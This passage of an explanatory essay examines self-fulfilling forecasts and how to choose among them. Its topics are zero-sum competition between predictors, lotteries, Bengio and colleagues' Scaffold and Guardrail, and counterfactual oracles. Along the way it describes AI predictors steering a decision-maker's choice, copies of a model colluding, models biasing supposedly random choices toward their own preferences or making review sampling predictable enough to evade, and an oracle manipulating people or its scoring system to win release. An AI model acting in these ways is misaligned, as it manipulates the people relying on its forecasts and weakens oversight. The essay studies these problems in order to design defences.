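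The principal still needs a rule for when the predictors disagree. In Hudson's main theorem, she believes the forecast she likes better for each option. Suppose both predictors understate A at 5% and report B as 10%. She takes B, and each scores 0. If one of them corrects its forecast for A to 60%, she takes A, and that predictor earns 0.605 at the other's expense. If both instead overstate B at 90%, she takes B, and either predictor can gain 1.28 by correcting its forecast to 10%, because she still believes the other's 90% and takes B.

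This is nearly the whole proof. A set of reports is an equilibrium if no predictor would gain by changing only their own report. In any equilibrium, every predictor expects a score of 0. If the reports lead the principal away from her best option, or are wrong about it, some predictor could expect more than 0 by telling the truth, so those reports can't be an equilibrium. Honest reports are always an equilibrium. The theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities and that the principal can rank all the possible forecasts consistently. Hudson proves similar results for other ways of using the reports.

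| How the principal uses the reports | What every equilibrium guarantees | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the more favorable forecast for each option | She takes the best option, and its forecast is honest | Two or more predictors |
| Averages the forecasts | The same | Exactly two predictors, and preferences that satisfy independence |
| Believes one predictor, picked at random | The same | Two or more predictors |
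| Takes an option on which the forecasts differ, if there is one | She takes the best option, and all forecasts are honest | No errors at all in the forecasts |
| Randomises among options she finds acceptable | The forecast for every option she might take is honest | The favorable-forecast rule, and mild conditions on how she randomises |

Independence means that the principal's preference between two gambles stays the same if each is mixed with the same third gamble. Averaging can fail with three predictors because one can no longer outweigh the others. Suppose A's true chance is 60% and B's is 55%, and all three predictors report 0% for A and 55% for B. Even if one changed its reports to 100% for A and 0% for B, the averages would be about 33% and 37%, and the principal would still choose B. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, shows that larger groups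 do work if predictors can form coalitions, or if the principal occasionally leaves one of them out of the average at random.

The fourth rule in the table gives the strongest guarantee but has little practical use, because the slightest random error in a forecast creates a disagreement, and the principal may then take an arbitrarily bad option. The last rule improves on the randomising of Chen and colleagues because the principal never has to risk an option she would refuse if she knew the truth.

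Most of the rules leave the forecasts for rejected options unreliable. Hudson shows that predictors can't misreport a rejected option too far, since a rival could then profit by getting the principal to take it. This limit has no effect in the example of A and B, where a predictor could report anything from 0% to just under 60% for B and lose nothing. A rival would have to exaggerate B by even more to get it chosen. The principal therefore learns that A is better but not how bad B is.

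Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule that gives these guarantees, whatever the principal's preferences, must have this zero-sum form. Developers are therefore unlikely to get such incentives by accident.

### The toy experiments

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random weights set the true probabilities. A simulated principal with randomly generated preferences chose among the actions and was more likely to choose those with better forecasts. Hudson trained models to predict the outcomes under the logarithmic score, and deliberately let the training account for how each forecast affected the principal's choice.

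In the first experiment, models trained without any safeguard became the most accurate about the actions the principal took, since they steered the principal towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility stopped improving. Hudson compared them with models trained in zero-sum competition, either against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts or against a slightly different version made by randomly switching off parts of the network. With both kinds of opponent, accuracy and the principal's utility kept rising.

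The second experiment started from models that already steered the principal. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the steering incentive directly, as expected mathematically, because the benefit of changing the choice is multiplied by the difference between the two scores, which is zero. Competing against a slightly different version removed the steering faster and more completely than either, but the improvement was significant only over removing the incentive directly. The findings held when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used a quadratic score, added more predictors or first trained the models on historical data.

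These experiments support the theory less than they might seem to. The main simulated principal gave every action some probability, so every forecast had some chance of being tested. The hard case is a principal who never tries the rejected options. One robustness check came closer to this by excluding actions with below-median utility, but the principal still randomised among the rest. The simulated world was also small enough for both competitors to learn much the same things about it.

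### Collusion and shared errors

Two predictors can't both raise their scores by colluding, because the scores always add up to zero, so they would need some other reason to collude. Suppose both would benefit if the principal took B, and they agree to report A as just under 10%. Either one could gain about 0.5 by reporting A honestly instead. The agreement holds only if B is worth more than that to each of them, or if they can punish betrayal later. Collusion is much easier to sustain when the options are close. If A's chance were 60% and B's 55%, they would need to understate A by only slightly more than five points, and either one would gain only about 0.005 by breaking the agreement.

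*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies experts with a stake in the decision. It proposes paying the expert an amount that offsets whatever the expert gains or loses from the principal's choice. This requires knowing the expert's interests, at least approximately, and the model assumes that the decision doesn't change the probability of the event. Neither condition holds for an AI with unknown goals whose forecast may cause a bank run.

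Even without an agreement, competition may give copies of one model no reason to be honest. Each might reason that the other will give the same report, since they run the same program, and so expect a score of 0 whatever it reports. Training against a frozen copy avoids this as long as the model treats the copy's answers as fixed, but the model may stop doing so after training.

Shared errors are harder to fix. If both predictors wrongly believe that A has a 5% chance, they report 5%, the principal takes B, and the error goes uncorrected because A is never tried. The scoring rule can at best reveal what the predictors believe. Two copies of a model will often share the same errors, so using models built by different teams may help expose them.

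If the predictors are different models, however, they again have an incentive to steer the principal's choice, because a predictor scores better when she takes an option its rival has misjudged. Suppose one predictor knows that A's chance is 60% and B's is 10%, while its rival is right about A but believes B's chance is 40%. If the principal averages their forecasts, the better-informed predictor can report A as 0% and B as 21%. The averages are then 30% for A and 30.5% for B, so she takes B, and the predictor that misled her scores 0.16.

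Believing the more favorable forecast protects the principal better here. The rival's honest 60% keeps A ranked first unless the better-informed predictor reports more than 60% for B, and that exaggeration would lose more points than the rival's mistake. As long as the rival is right about A, steering the choice improves the predictor's score only if the rival's error about B is larger than the true gap between the options, so the principal loses less than the size of that error. Hudson leaves open what can be proved when predictors have different information.

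### When the option is an announcement

The impossibility result applies to announcements, as the falsified bank list showed. Hudson's main theorem also applies if depositors see only the number that the newspaper prints, because the chance of a run after printing 10% is then fixed at f(0.1), whatever the predictors privately told the officials. Unlike Hudson's principal, the officials care whether the printed number matches the forecast of what follows. The proof still works if they rank each number together with its forecast, putting self-consistent pairs first and, among those, preferring pairs with a lower chance of a run. If one predictor denied the 10% forecast, a rival could gain by confirming it.

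If depositors can read the predictors' own forecasts, the argument fails, because a predictor can change the outcome on which both are scored. For example, a newspaper might publish the average of two competing forecasts for the bank. If both predictors say 90% and one switches to 0%, the published average falls to 45%, the chance of a run drops to about 41%, and the predictor that switched gains about 0.13 for being nearer the truth. If both say 60%, even a small change improves the score of the predictor that makes it. The only shared forecast that neither gains by changing is 10%. That happens to be the calm forecast, but with a mirror-image curve it would be 90%, so competition would select the outcome without anyone choosing it.

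*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a paper on scoring advice given in ordinary language, treats randomised decisions and zero-sum scores as interchangeable fixes. They differ for announcements, because randomising changes what depositors can infer from the printed number. If depositors know that the newspaper sometimes prints an alarming forecast just to test it, they may react less to any alarming forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues note that in their setting, randomising would mean manipulating the reaction function. The self-consistent forecasts might then no longer be 10%, 60% and 90%. Zero-sum scoring doesn't require the newspaper to behave differently.

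Both methods need a full description of each option. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks only which restaurant to visit. The predictor can still influence what the diner orders, perhaps by forecasting that an expensive dish will disappoint. "Print 10%" similarly does not specify the headline, the accompanying article or next week's forecast, and a prediction that reaches the editors may influence all of these. More detailed options limit what the predictor can influence but make the list longer.

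For long lists, Hudson proposes splitting the options into two halves and asking what would happen if the final choice came from each half. The principal keeps the better half and repeats. The 59,049 combinations for ten unrelated banks would take 16 rounds. The incentives for honesty remain because each predictor still expects a score of 0 from every later round. To shorten the process further, a predictor outside the competition can guess the final choice, and that option is then compared with all the others together. But the theorem assumes that the predictors already know what every option would lead to and how the later rounds would go, so they would have to do the hard computation that the officials avoid.

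## Letting chance choose

Officials who choose from a list need some authority to do so, and a predictor that expects them to choose has a reason to make some entries look worse than they are. A random draw avoids both problems. If a lottery decides between 10%, 60% and 90%, nobody has preferred one outcome to another, and the predictor gains nothing by exaggerating the harm that would follow from printing 10%. (It could still keep a forecast off the list altogether.)

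Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein have suggested that an AI that picks among self-consistent forecasts at random may be less dangerous than one that picks by score, since proper scoring rules favor extreme forecasts. They add that finding the forecasts still takes optimisation, and nothing directs that optimisation towards what people want. This hardly matters for a single probability, because a simple search finds every self-consistent forecast. But if a forecast covers many connected events, a powerful search might find some that come true only because announcing them causes panic. A person reading the list would probably cross those out, whereas a random draw would give them the same chance as any other. If one entry in fifty is a catastrophe, each draw has a 2% chance of picking it, and over a hundred such forecasts the chance of picking at least one is 87%.

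### Why the draw has to happen outside the model

A score-maximising predictor has no reason to randomise on its own. If it tossed a coin to choose between announcing 10% and 90%, its expected score would be 0.82, the same as for announcing either one and less than the 0.892 it gets by announcing that a run is certain. As long as depositors react only to the printed number, the expected score of any mixture is an average of the expected scores of its parts, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

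Telling a model to choose at random doesn't work reliably either. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked language models to rate 100 leisure activities and then, in separate conversations, to pick between two of them "completely at random" for a group of friends. GPT-5.5 tended to pick the activities it had rated higher, with a correlation of 0.82 between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it. Giving it a clock that reads to a millionth of a second, whose last digit is about as random as a coin flip, lowered the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often decided what the digits meant after seeing them. In one case Claude Opus 4.7, which had rated climbing Mount Baldy above going to a nightclub, took an even number to mean the first option when that option was the climb, and used a different rule when it wasn't. With a tool that flipped a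 coin, where heads naturally means the first option, GPT-5.5's correlation dropped to 0.14. Two Claude models showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting, but the biased models mostly described their choices as random.

A model's choices can also be predictable when it has no apparent preference. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) told models to send about 1% of customer requests, selected at random, to human review. Most of the models sent few or none. GPT-6 Sol sent 17 of 1,008, close to the target, but all 17 were among the 18 requests with ID numbers in the lowest 1% of the possible range. Anyone who knew this and controlled their own number could avoid review. When the prompt supplied a random number for each request, each of the four models tested followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008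 cases.

The remedy is to make the draw outside the model. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, a few lines of ordinary code in the scaffold could do this, using a fresh random number that neither the model nor the officials can foresee. Before anyone sees that number, the officials must settle the list and decide which entry each number stands for. Physical lotteries need the same care. In 1969 the US government drew birthdays to set the order of the military draft, but its staff mixed the capsules so poorly that dates late in the year came up too early.

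### Different ways to draw at random

An instruction to pick at random is incomplete until somebody names the distribution. For the bank, each of the following procedures is a lottery.

| Procedure | Chance of printing 0.1 | Chance of printing 0.6 | Chance of printing 0.9 | Average chance of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for all three forecasts | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.533 |
| Equal chances for the two stable forecasts | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
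| A random starting point between 0 and 1, then repeated re-forecasting | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| The average of two random numbers as the starting point, then repeated re-forecasting | 0.68 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.356 |

Across a hundred such banks, an equal draw over the full list leads to about 18 more runs than the procedure in the bottom row. The weights can also be unequal. A lottery that picked 0.1 seven times in eight and 0.9 once in eight would give an average forecast of 20%. Whoever sets the weights could put the average anywhere from 10% to 90% and still truthfully tell the public that chance had decided.

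An equal draw over the full list seems the most natural, because it requires no judgement about the entries. It also has what Heitzig calls value symmetry, meaning that it works the same way if one asks for the chance that the bank escapes a run instead of the chance that it suffers one. The list becomes 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and each announcement is as likely as before. Although the draw treats the entries alike, a run is still more likely than not, because two of the three original entries lie above one half.

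Drawing a starting point doesn't require a list of self-fulfilling forecasts. For large sets of connected questions, where nobody knows an efficient way to make that list, this may be the only kind of draw that anyone can carry out. But each forecast's chance then depends on how many starting points lead to it, regardless of whether people would want the outcome. Re-forecasting may also never settle, because if people react strongly enough against what they read, errors grow each round and the numbers can swing back and forth indefinitely.

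Someone also has to decide how many draws to make. If the newspaper makes a separate draw between 0.1 and 0.9 for each of a hundred unrelated banks, it can expect 50 runs, and the number will almost certainly lie between 35 and 65. If it makes one draw and prints the same forecast for every bank, the average is still 50, but the actual number of runs will be close to either 10 or 90. Models that do their own randomising can produce this second pattern by accident. Ezaki and colleagues had groups of four copies of GPT-6 Sol decide separately whether to take part in a task, with a target of one third taking part. When all four saw the same identification number, the overall rate stayed close to the target, but all four made the same choice in 91% of groups, compared with 19% for independent draws. Successive draws can also compound, like the steps of a random walk, if each result changes the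 conditions for the next.

### Duplicate entries and continuous ranges

The result of an equal draw depends on how many entries the list has, and small details can change that number. Suppose depositors' reactions are slightly less smooth than the formula, so that near the top the curve crosses the diagonal at 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91 instead of only at 0.90. No depositor would notice the difference, but the list now has five entries, and an equal draw gives an average chance of a run of 68% instead of 53%. Drawing a starting point is much less sensitive to this, because starts above 0.6 still end up close to 0.9.

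The code could merge neighboring entries before the draw, but then someone has to decide how close two forecasts must be to count as the same. If that distance is one point, ten forecasts spaced one point apart merge into a single entry, even though the lowest and highest are nine points apart.

Sometimes there are no separate entries to count, because every number in a range is self-consistent. If the range runs from 20% to 80%, drawing a probability uniformly from it gives an average of 50%. One could just as well draw uniformly from the odds in favor of a run, which go from 1 to 4 up to 4 to 1, and the average probability would then be 63%. Drawing uniformly from the odds against a run gives 37%. If the question also has an isolated self-consistent forecast of 90%, a uniform draw over all the self-consistent forecasts will practically never pick it, because a single point has no width.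 Tossing a coin between the range and the point would pick the point half the time.

### When no single forecast is correct

Randomness can also help a forecaster who has no correct forecast to give. This use of randomness has a different purpose from a lottery between correct forecasts, and it doesn't make the forecaster neutral between outcomes.

Calibration is a test of a forecaster's long-run record. When a calibrated forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. A forecaster who uses a deterministic method can fail this test badly, for example if it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, because it then rains after every low forecast and never after a high one. In 1998 the statistician Dean Foster and the economist Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated in the long run whatever happens, even if an opponent who knows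 the method and all past forecasts controls the weather. The result requires the opponent to fix each day's weather before seeing that day's random draw.

A later, simpler version of the method shows why this works. The forecaster uses only whole percentages and keeps a record of how each has turned out. If one has been accurate, the forecaster announces it. If none has, each has been either too low or too high. Since 0% can't have been too high and 100% can't have been too low, there must be a percentage that has been too low right below one that has been too high. The forecaster picks one of these two at random, with the odds set so that the errors don't build up on average, whether or not it rains.

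The condition about timing usually fails for published forecasts, because people react to the number they read. Take the earlier regulator, whose rescues make the true chance of a run 10% after a forecast of at least 50%, against 80% after any lower one. The newspaper could print 49.9% with probability 4/7 and 50% with probability 3/7. The overall chance of a run would then be

4/7 × 80% + 3/7 × 10% = 50%.

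A reader who grouped together all forecasts of about 50% would find the newspaper's record perfect. But each time the true chance was either 80% or 10%, and anyone who knew the regulator's rule could tell which.

Calibration also doesn't determine which of the bank's three forecasts to print, because a newspaper that always printed the same one would be calibrated whichever forecast that was.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses randomness to avoid a paradox about programs that predict one another. The oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than 50%?" It must answer yes if the probability is above the stated number and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the two are equal. The programs can all consult the same oracle, so a program could ask this question about itself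 and then do the opposite, outputting 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be false. But if it says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly 50% and the rules permit both answers. No other odds would satisfy the rules in this case, so nobody has to choose them.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such oracles exist, but there can be many of them. If we reverse the program, so that it outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, an oracle can consistently answer yes always, never, or half the time, much as the newspaper could correctly print any of its three forecasts. Similarly, agents in a game that use a reflective oracle to find their best actions play a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium of the game there is an oracle that leads them to it. The selection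 step therefore remains, because something else has to determine which oracle they use.

### Whether people follow a random announcement

If depositors know that a lottery picked the number in the newspaper, a forecast of 90% may no longer be self-consistent. They learn nothing about the bank's loans from the draw, but it can still set off a run if each depositor expects the others to act on it. Economists call such a random public signal a sunspot, after William Stanley Jevons's theory that solar activity drove the business cycle.

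Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, gave the first direct evidence that such signals can move markets. The effect depended on what traders could see of one another's behavior. The signal always affected the outcome in a call market, which collects hidden orders and executes them together, but only occasionally in a double auction, where traders can see one another's bids and offers. Traders also needed a common understanding of what the signal meant. A newspaper forecast of a "90% chance of a run" is hard to misunderstand, but depositors may pay less attention to it if they can see whether a queue is forming outside the bank.

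Jasmina Arifovic and Janet Hua Jiang tested random announcements in laboratory bank-run games. The announcements affected withdrawals mainly when it was unclear what other depositors would do, and had little effect when one outcome was clearly easier to coordinate on. In the experiment described in *Sunspots in Global Games*, subjects decided whether to join a speculative attack and could pay to read an announcement unrelated to their payoffs. Most groups came to ignore it, but about a third coordinated on it. On average, subjects thought twice as many people were following the announcement as actually were.

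People may be less willing to follow a draw that leaves them worse off. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested this with the game of Chicken, in which two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 7. If only one defects, the defector earns 9 and the other player 3. If both defect, neither earns anything. In the equilibrium where the players randomise independently, each earns 5.4 on average. In half of the rounds, the experimenters drew a pair of actions from a distribution that everyone knew and privately recommended to each player their own action from the pair. The distribution differed between groups.

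| Recommendations | Both defect | One defects | Both cooperate | Average payoff if both follow | Is it best to follow if the other player does? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6 | Yes |
| Good | 0% | 67% | 33% | 6.33 | Yes |
| Bad | 20% | 80% | 0% | 4.8 | Yes |
| Very good | 0% | 20% | 80% | 6.8 | Not when told to cooperate |

Even the bad recommendations are worth following if the other player follows them. A player told to defect expects 6 from defecting and 5.67 from cooperating. A player told to cooperate can infer that the other will defect, so cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns nothing. Yet subjects followed the bad recommendations less often than the Nash or good ones. They also followed the very good ones less often, under which a player told to cooperate expects 6.56 from cooperating but 8 from defecting. In nearly every case, subjects followed recommendations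 more often than would be expected by chance, but in every treatment they sometimes went against them.

The reluctance may come from doubt that the other player will comply. In a similar game in Cason and Sharma's *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (2007), subjects followed the recommendations about 80% of the time in the basic version. They followed them more readily when they played against robots that always complied, even if another person received the robot's earnings. This suggests that they had held back because they didn't trust the other player, not because they minded how much that player earned.

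These games suggest that depositors may follow a randomly drawn forecast of 10% more readily than one of 90%. The comparison is loose, because a depositor who acts on an alarming forecast takes the safe course by withdrawing, while a Chicken player who follows a recommendation to defect may end up with nothing. If depositors did discount alarming forecasts that they knew came from a lottery, publishing 90% might lead to only a 70% chance of a run. The 90% forecast would then not be self-fulfilling, so it would not belong in the draw.

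### Accepting the result, and vetoes

If 90% is still self-consistent under the lottery, depositors who read that forecast will act on it even if they feel no duty to, because each wants to get their money out before the others do. The officials, however, have to be willing to accept the result. They know that 10% would have been just as correct, and they can still stop the newspaper from printing the 90% forecast after they see that the lottery has picked it.

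Duffy and Feltovich describe a lottery that players have reason to honor even after the draw. Two players in a game of Chicken let a coin decide which of them defects. Each expects to earn 6, more than the 5.4 they would expect in the game's mixed-strategy equilibrium. The player who loses the toss still earns 3 by cooperating and would earn nothing by defecting. Officials who want to protect depositors have no such reason to publish a 90% forecast when the draw selects it, because they would do better by breaking their word.

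People accept lotteries when somebody has to bear a burden and nobody has a better claim than others to escape it, as with a military draft. This is true of the three towns that couldn't settle by majority vote which of them should face a likely bank run. An equal draw gives each town a one-third chance of being chosen. But with a single bank, nearly all depositors would rather have the 10% forecast. Someone who lost savings in a run would have good reason to ask why officials had left it to chance when a lower forecast would also have been correct.

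Adding a veto as a safeguard removes the neutrality that justified the draw. Suppose the code picks 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, and officials may reject the result once and draw again. If they always reject 0.9, the newspaper prints it only when it comes up twice in a row, and the average chance of a run falls from 50% to 30%. With three vetoes it falls to 15%. With unlimited vetoes it falls to 10%, and the officials have in effect chosen the forecast themselves. An investor who had bet against the bank could use a single veto to raise the average to 70%. A veto also gives the predictor a reason to slant its descriptions again, since whoever holds the veto will rely on them.

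Officials might instead print nothing if the lottery picked 90%. Depositors who knew the procedure would then realize what the silence meant, and could treat it as a signal to withdraw.

A more open method is to cross out unacceptable forecasts before the draw, using criteria the officials have already published, and let chance pick from the rest. This works well when the remaining forecasts differ mainly in who bears the harm. For the single bank, almost any criterion meant to protect depositors would rule out 90% and probably 60% as well, leaving nothing for chance to decide.

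## Committing in advance to a rule or a forecast

People can write criteria for choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts before they know which forecasts a question will have, and so before they know whom the choice will favor. If only one forecast meets the published criteria, nobody needs a lottery. People can also fix a starting number and a procedure for revising it. Or they can ask the predictor what would happen if nobody read its answer. That question has one correct answer even when several published forecasts could come true.

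### The Predictor and the Scaffold

Bengio and colleagues divide their Scientist AI into two parts. The Predictor is a trained network that takes a question y and some context x and returns a probability, Q(y | x). The Scaffold is ordinary code that puts questions to the Predictor and decides what to release, if anything. It looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(announce q)).

The "do" marks the announcement as an intervention. For the bank, the right-hand side is the Predictor's estimate of f(q), so this is the usual condition for a self-consistent forecast.

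The Predictor gives one answer for each hypothetical announcement, such as 24.6% if the newspaper prints 30% and 90% if it prints 90%, so it never has to choose between solutions. The choice arises only when the Scaffold has to release a single number. Bengio and colleagues therefore require explicit, audited criteria for every selection the Scaffold makes. They also forbid training that rewards the Predictor for the effects of its forecasts.

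Their examples of acceptable criteria include the Predictor's performance on its training objective, its calibration on data already collected, its results on fixed tests, the gap between the two sides of the equation, and the predicted probability of a specified harm. The first three measure the Predictor, so they can't distinguish between the bank's three forecasts, which all come from the same Predictor.

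The gap doesn't help either, since it is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%. If the search stops slightly short of each solution, the gaps differ, but only because the curve runs closer to the diagonal near some solutions than near others, which is irrelevant to the choice. Missing a solution by a small distance leaves a gap of 0.6 times that distance near 10%, 0.36 times near 90% and 0.225 times near 60%. A rule that released the forecast with the smallest gap would therefore tend to pick 60%.

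The gap is more useful when no forecast satisfies the condition and the Scaffold uses the closest one instead. Even that forecast can miss by 30 points, as with the regulator who rescues banks, so a sensible written rule would also include a maximum gap, above which the newspaper prints nothing.

This leaves predicted harm as the only criterion on the list that can choose between the bank's forecasts on relevant grounds.

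### Who defines the harm, and who estimates it

If the harm is a run at this bank, a rule that selects the forecast with the lowest predicted harm prints 10%. The Scaffold's safety check, which Bengio and colleagues call the Guardrail, uses the same kind of estimate to compare the odds of harm after a release with the odds if nothing is released. Suppose the chance of a run with no release is 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. Printing 60% makes the odds 3.5 times as high, and printing 90% makes them 21 times as high. A Guardrail with a threefold limit on the increase blocks both forecasts, while one with a fivefold limit blocks only 90%.

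Because the Guardrail checks one release at a time, small increases in risk can accumulate. Suppose the odds of a nationwide panic start at 1 to 999 and each of ten forecasts doubles them. Every forecast could pass, and the final odds would be about even. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a risk budget for a whole series of releases, but they leave the details to later work.

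They also leave the definition of harm to the designers. They say that a definition that withstood optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own, but that an imperfect one is good enough for their purposes. An imperfect definition is easier to accept for the Guardrail, which needs a definition that recognises disasters, than for a tie-break, which uses the definition to settle every question that has several self-consistent forecasts, including those where reasonable people disagree about what counts as harm. For an insolvent bank, a tie-break would pick the calm forecast if harm were defined as "a run at this bank", but perhaps an alarming one if it were defined as "a loss of more than a billion dollars for the deposit insurer".

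Picking the lowest estimate also tends to pick an underestimate. Suppose several forecasts are equally harmful and the Predictor's harm estimates contain independent random errors. With three forecasts, the lowest estimate will be too low by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. Ten unrelated banks with three forecasts each have 59,049 combinations, and the lowest estimate among those will be too low by about 4.3 standard deviations on average.

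Using the same model to make the forecasts and estimate the harm avoids working out twice how people would react to each announcement, but the model's errors then affect both steps. Suppose the Predictor overestimates the chance of a run by 5.5 points after every possible announcement. The lower two crossings disappear, the upper one moves to the edge, and the search finds that only a forecast of 100% is self-consistent. The rule would print 100%, which actually leads to a 94.6% chance of a run. A second model that only estimated harm couldn't put 10% back on the list of self-consistent forecasts. It would also have to estimate the chance of a run after each announcement, and people could then investigate when the two models' lists differed.

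A single mistake can also decide a tie-break. Bengio and colleagues base their safety argument on harms that require many coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare among trained Predictors. One bank run is much smaller than the catastrophes they have in mind, but a single bad estimate of what follows a 10% forecast could make the rule output 60%, and their argument does little to rule that out.

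If depositors know that the newspaper always prints the lowest self-consistent forecast, they can infer from a 90% headline that no lower forecast would have come true. They may find this more alarming than a 90% forecast chosen by lottery, so the Predictor has to account for that inference when it estimates their reaction.

### Re-forecasting from a fixed starting value

Officials can commit to a procedure instead of defining harm. They fix a starting number, and the code computes each new forecast from the previous one until the number stops changing. They publish nothing until then.

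Starting from 30%, the bank's forecast falls to 24.6%, then to about 19.5%, 15.5% and 12.7%, and eventually settles at 10%. Starting from 70%, it rises to 71.8%, 73.8% and 75.9%, and eventually settles at 90%. The procedure needs one question per round and no list of alternatives. The lower sequence is within one percentage point of its final value after six rounds, and the upper sequence after twelve.

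The starting number decides the result, so the officials need a good reason for choosing it. Even a neutral-looking start of 50% always leads to the calm forecast on this curve. It would always lead to the alarming one on the mirror-image curve, with crossings at 10%, 40% and 90%.

The silent baseline is less arbitrary because it is a fact about the bank. Heitzig argues that leaving out self-consistent forecasts that re-forecasting from the baseline doesn't reach is right, since a person who honestly starts there won't reach them either. Heitzig uses re-forecasting to construct a range and doesn't recommend publishing only the end point. In the startup example, the baseline is 40% and the unstable forecast is 80%, so re-forecasting ends at 10%. The founder never learns that 90% would also have come true, although that is probably the most useful thing the oracle could have told her. Small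 errors in the baseline matter a great deal near the unstable forecast, since 79% leads to 10% and 81% leads to 90%. Few people could estimate a startup's chances that precisely.

If a newspaper that updates every day starts from its last published forecast, a temporary problem can become permanent. Suppose the newspaper is printing 10% and re-forecasts once a day when a false rumor raises the chance of a run by ten points, whatever the newspaper prints. The forecast rises to 20%, then about 26% and 31%, and reaches 70% after nine days. The bank then disproves the rumor, and depositors go back to reacting as they did before. But the forecast is now above 60%, so it keeps rising to 90%. If the newspaper had instead restarted from the silent baseline of 30%, the forecast would have returned to 10%.

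### Training that treats the outcome as given

Developers can unintentionally produce the same sequence by retraining a model. In repeated risk minimisation, they release a model, collect the outcomes that follow, and fit the next model to be as accurate as possible on those outcomes. If the last forecast was p, the event happened with probability f(p), so under a strictly proper scoring rule the best new forecast is f(p). Each retraining is therefore one round of re-forecasting, except that readers see every intermediate forecast, and all of them are wrong until the process settles.

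More often, developers adjust a model in small steps, each in the direction that raises its score. That direction is the gradient, which for a single forecast is just the slope of the expected score. Under the quadratic score it is

4(f(p) − p) + (4p − 2)f′(p),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. The first term moves the forecast towards the probability that it produces. The second comes from the forecast's influence on the event, and rewards changes that make the event more predictable. At an accurate forecast of 90%, the first term is zero and the second is about 1.02, so training would push the forecast above 90%.

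A stop-gradient is an instruction in the training code to treat a quantity as a constant when calculating the slope. Applying it to f(p) removes the second term, and the remaining term is zero only when f(p) = p. This is the reasoning behind the title of Treutlein and Hudson's post, *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. The instruction matters most when developers train a model against a simulation of its readers. If they instead adjust each forecast towards the real outcome, they leave out the second term automatically, because the code can't calculate how readers would have reacted to a slightly different forecast.

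Small steps can also make a forecast settle when full re-forecasting would not. Suppose drivers react against a traffic forecast, so that each point added to it lowers the true figure by 1.5 points. With full re-forecasting, a forecast that is 2 points too high is followed by one that is 3 points too low, then one that is 4.5 points too high, and the errors keep growing. If the forecast instead moves only halfway towards the true figure each time, one that is 2 points too high is followed by one that is only half a point too low. For the bank, small steps lead to the same final forecasts as large ones, and 60% is still the dividing line.

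Oesterheld and colleagues find a similar result for prediction markets. If each trader has little weight, the market's forecast is close to a self-consistent one, since no trader gains much by using a bet to influence the event. If a model is trained to treat outcomes as given, which self-consistent forecast it makes depends on accidents such as its initial settings.

Those accidents favor stable forecasts, because retraining moves away from unstable ones. Stable forecasts are often the ones people follow most readily. For example, someone might regularly ask a machine what they will do that evening and usually do what it predicts, provided they understand the prediction. Predictions that work well as suggestions come true and survive retraining, while the others gradually disappear. The person becomes more predictable, even though no part of the training rewarded that.

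### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, avoid self-fulfilling forecasts by having the predictor estimate what will happen if nobody reads its answer. Training rewards the predictor only when nobody reads the answer. They call this design a counterfactual oracle, and its answer is a sealed forecast.

Each time the predictor gives an answer, a random draw decides with some small probability that the answer stays hidden. Call this event E. If E happens, an automatic system records the answer, waits for the outcome and calculates the reward. If E doesn't happen, the operators switch the predictor off with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer. The reward is

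R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't, S is a proper scoring rule, F is the quantity in question and o is the predictor's answer.

When E happens, nobody reads the answer, so it can't affect the outcome through readers. The scoring rule then works as it does for weather forecasts, and the best answer is the expected value of F given E. For the bank, this is the silent baseline of 30%, which has an expected quadratic score of 0.58 when E happens. A forecast of 100%, which scored 0.892 when depositors read it, would have an expected score of −0.40. The probability of E multiplies both scores, so 30% is still the best answer even if E is rare.

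Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted the design to be safe under very pessimistic assumptions. They supposed that some answer would persuade the operators to release the oracle, and that the oracle valued its release above everything else. Under the sealed design, the oracle gets no reward for a message that people read, and a message they don't read can't persuade them. This holds only if the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scoring system.

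The design also settles the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts, since the silent baseline doesn't depend on which of them people would follow. The baseline exists even when no published forecast would be correct, as with the regulator. The design's weakness is that the newspaper publishes a forecast made for the case where nothing is published. If it prints the sealed forecast of 30%, the chance of a run falls to 24.6%.

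Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated both properties by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's forecast was hidden from investors, each company earned a fixed profit between 0 and 25. When investors saw the forecast, the company earned 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the forecast. For example, if a company's fixed profit was 6 and investors saw a forecast of 6, it earned 7.8. During training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, because it was still predicting what companies would earn if the forecast were hidden.

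### What sealed training requires

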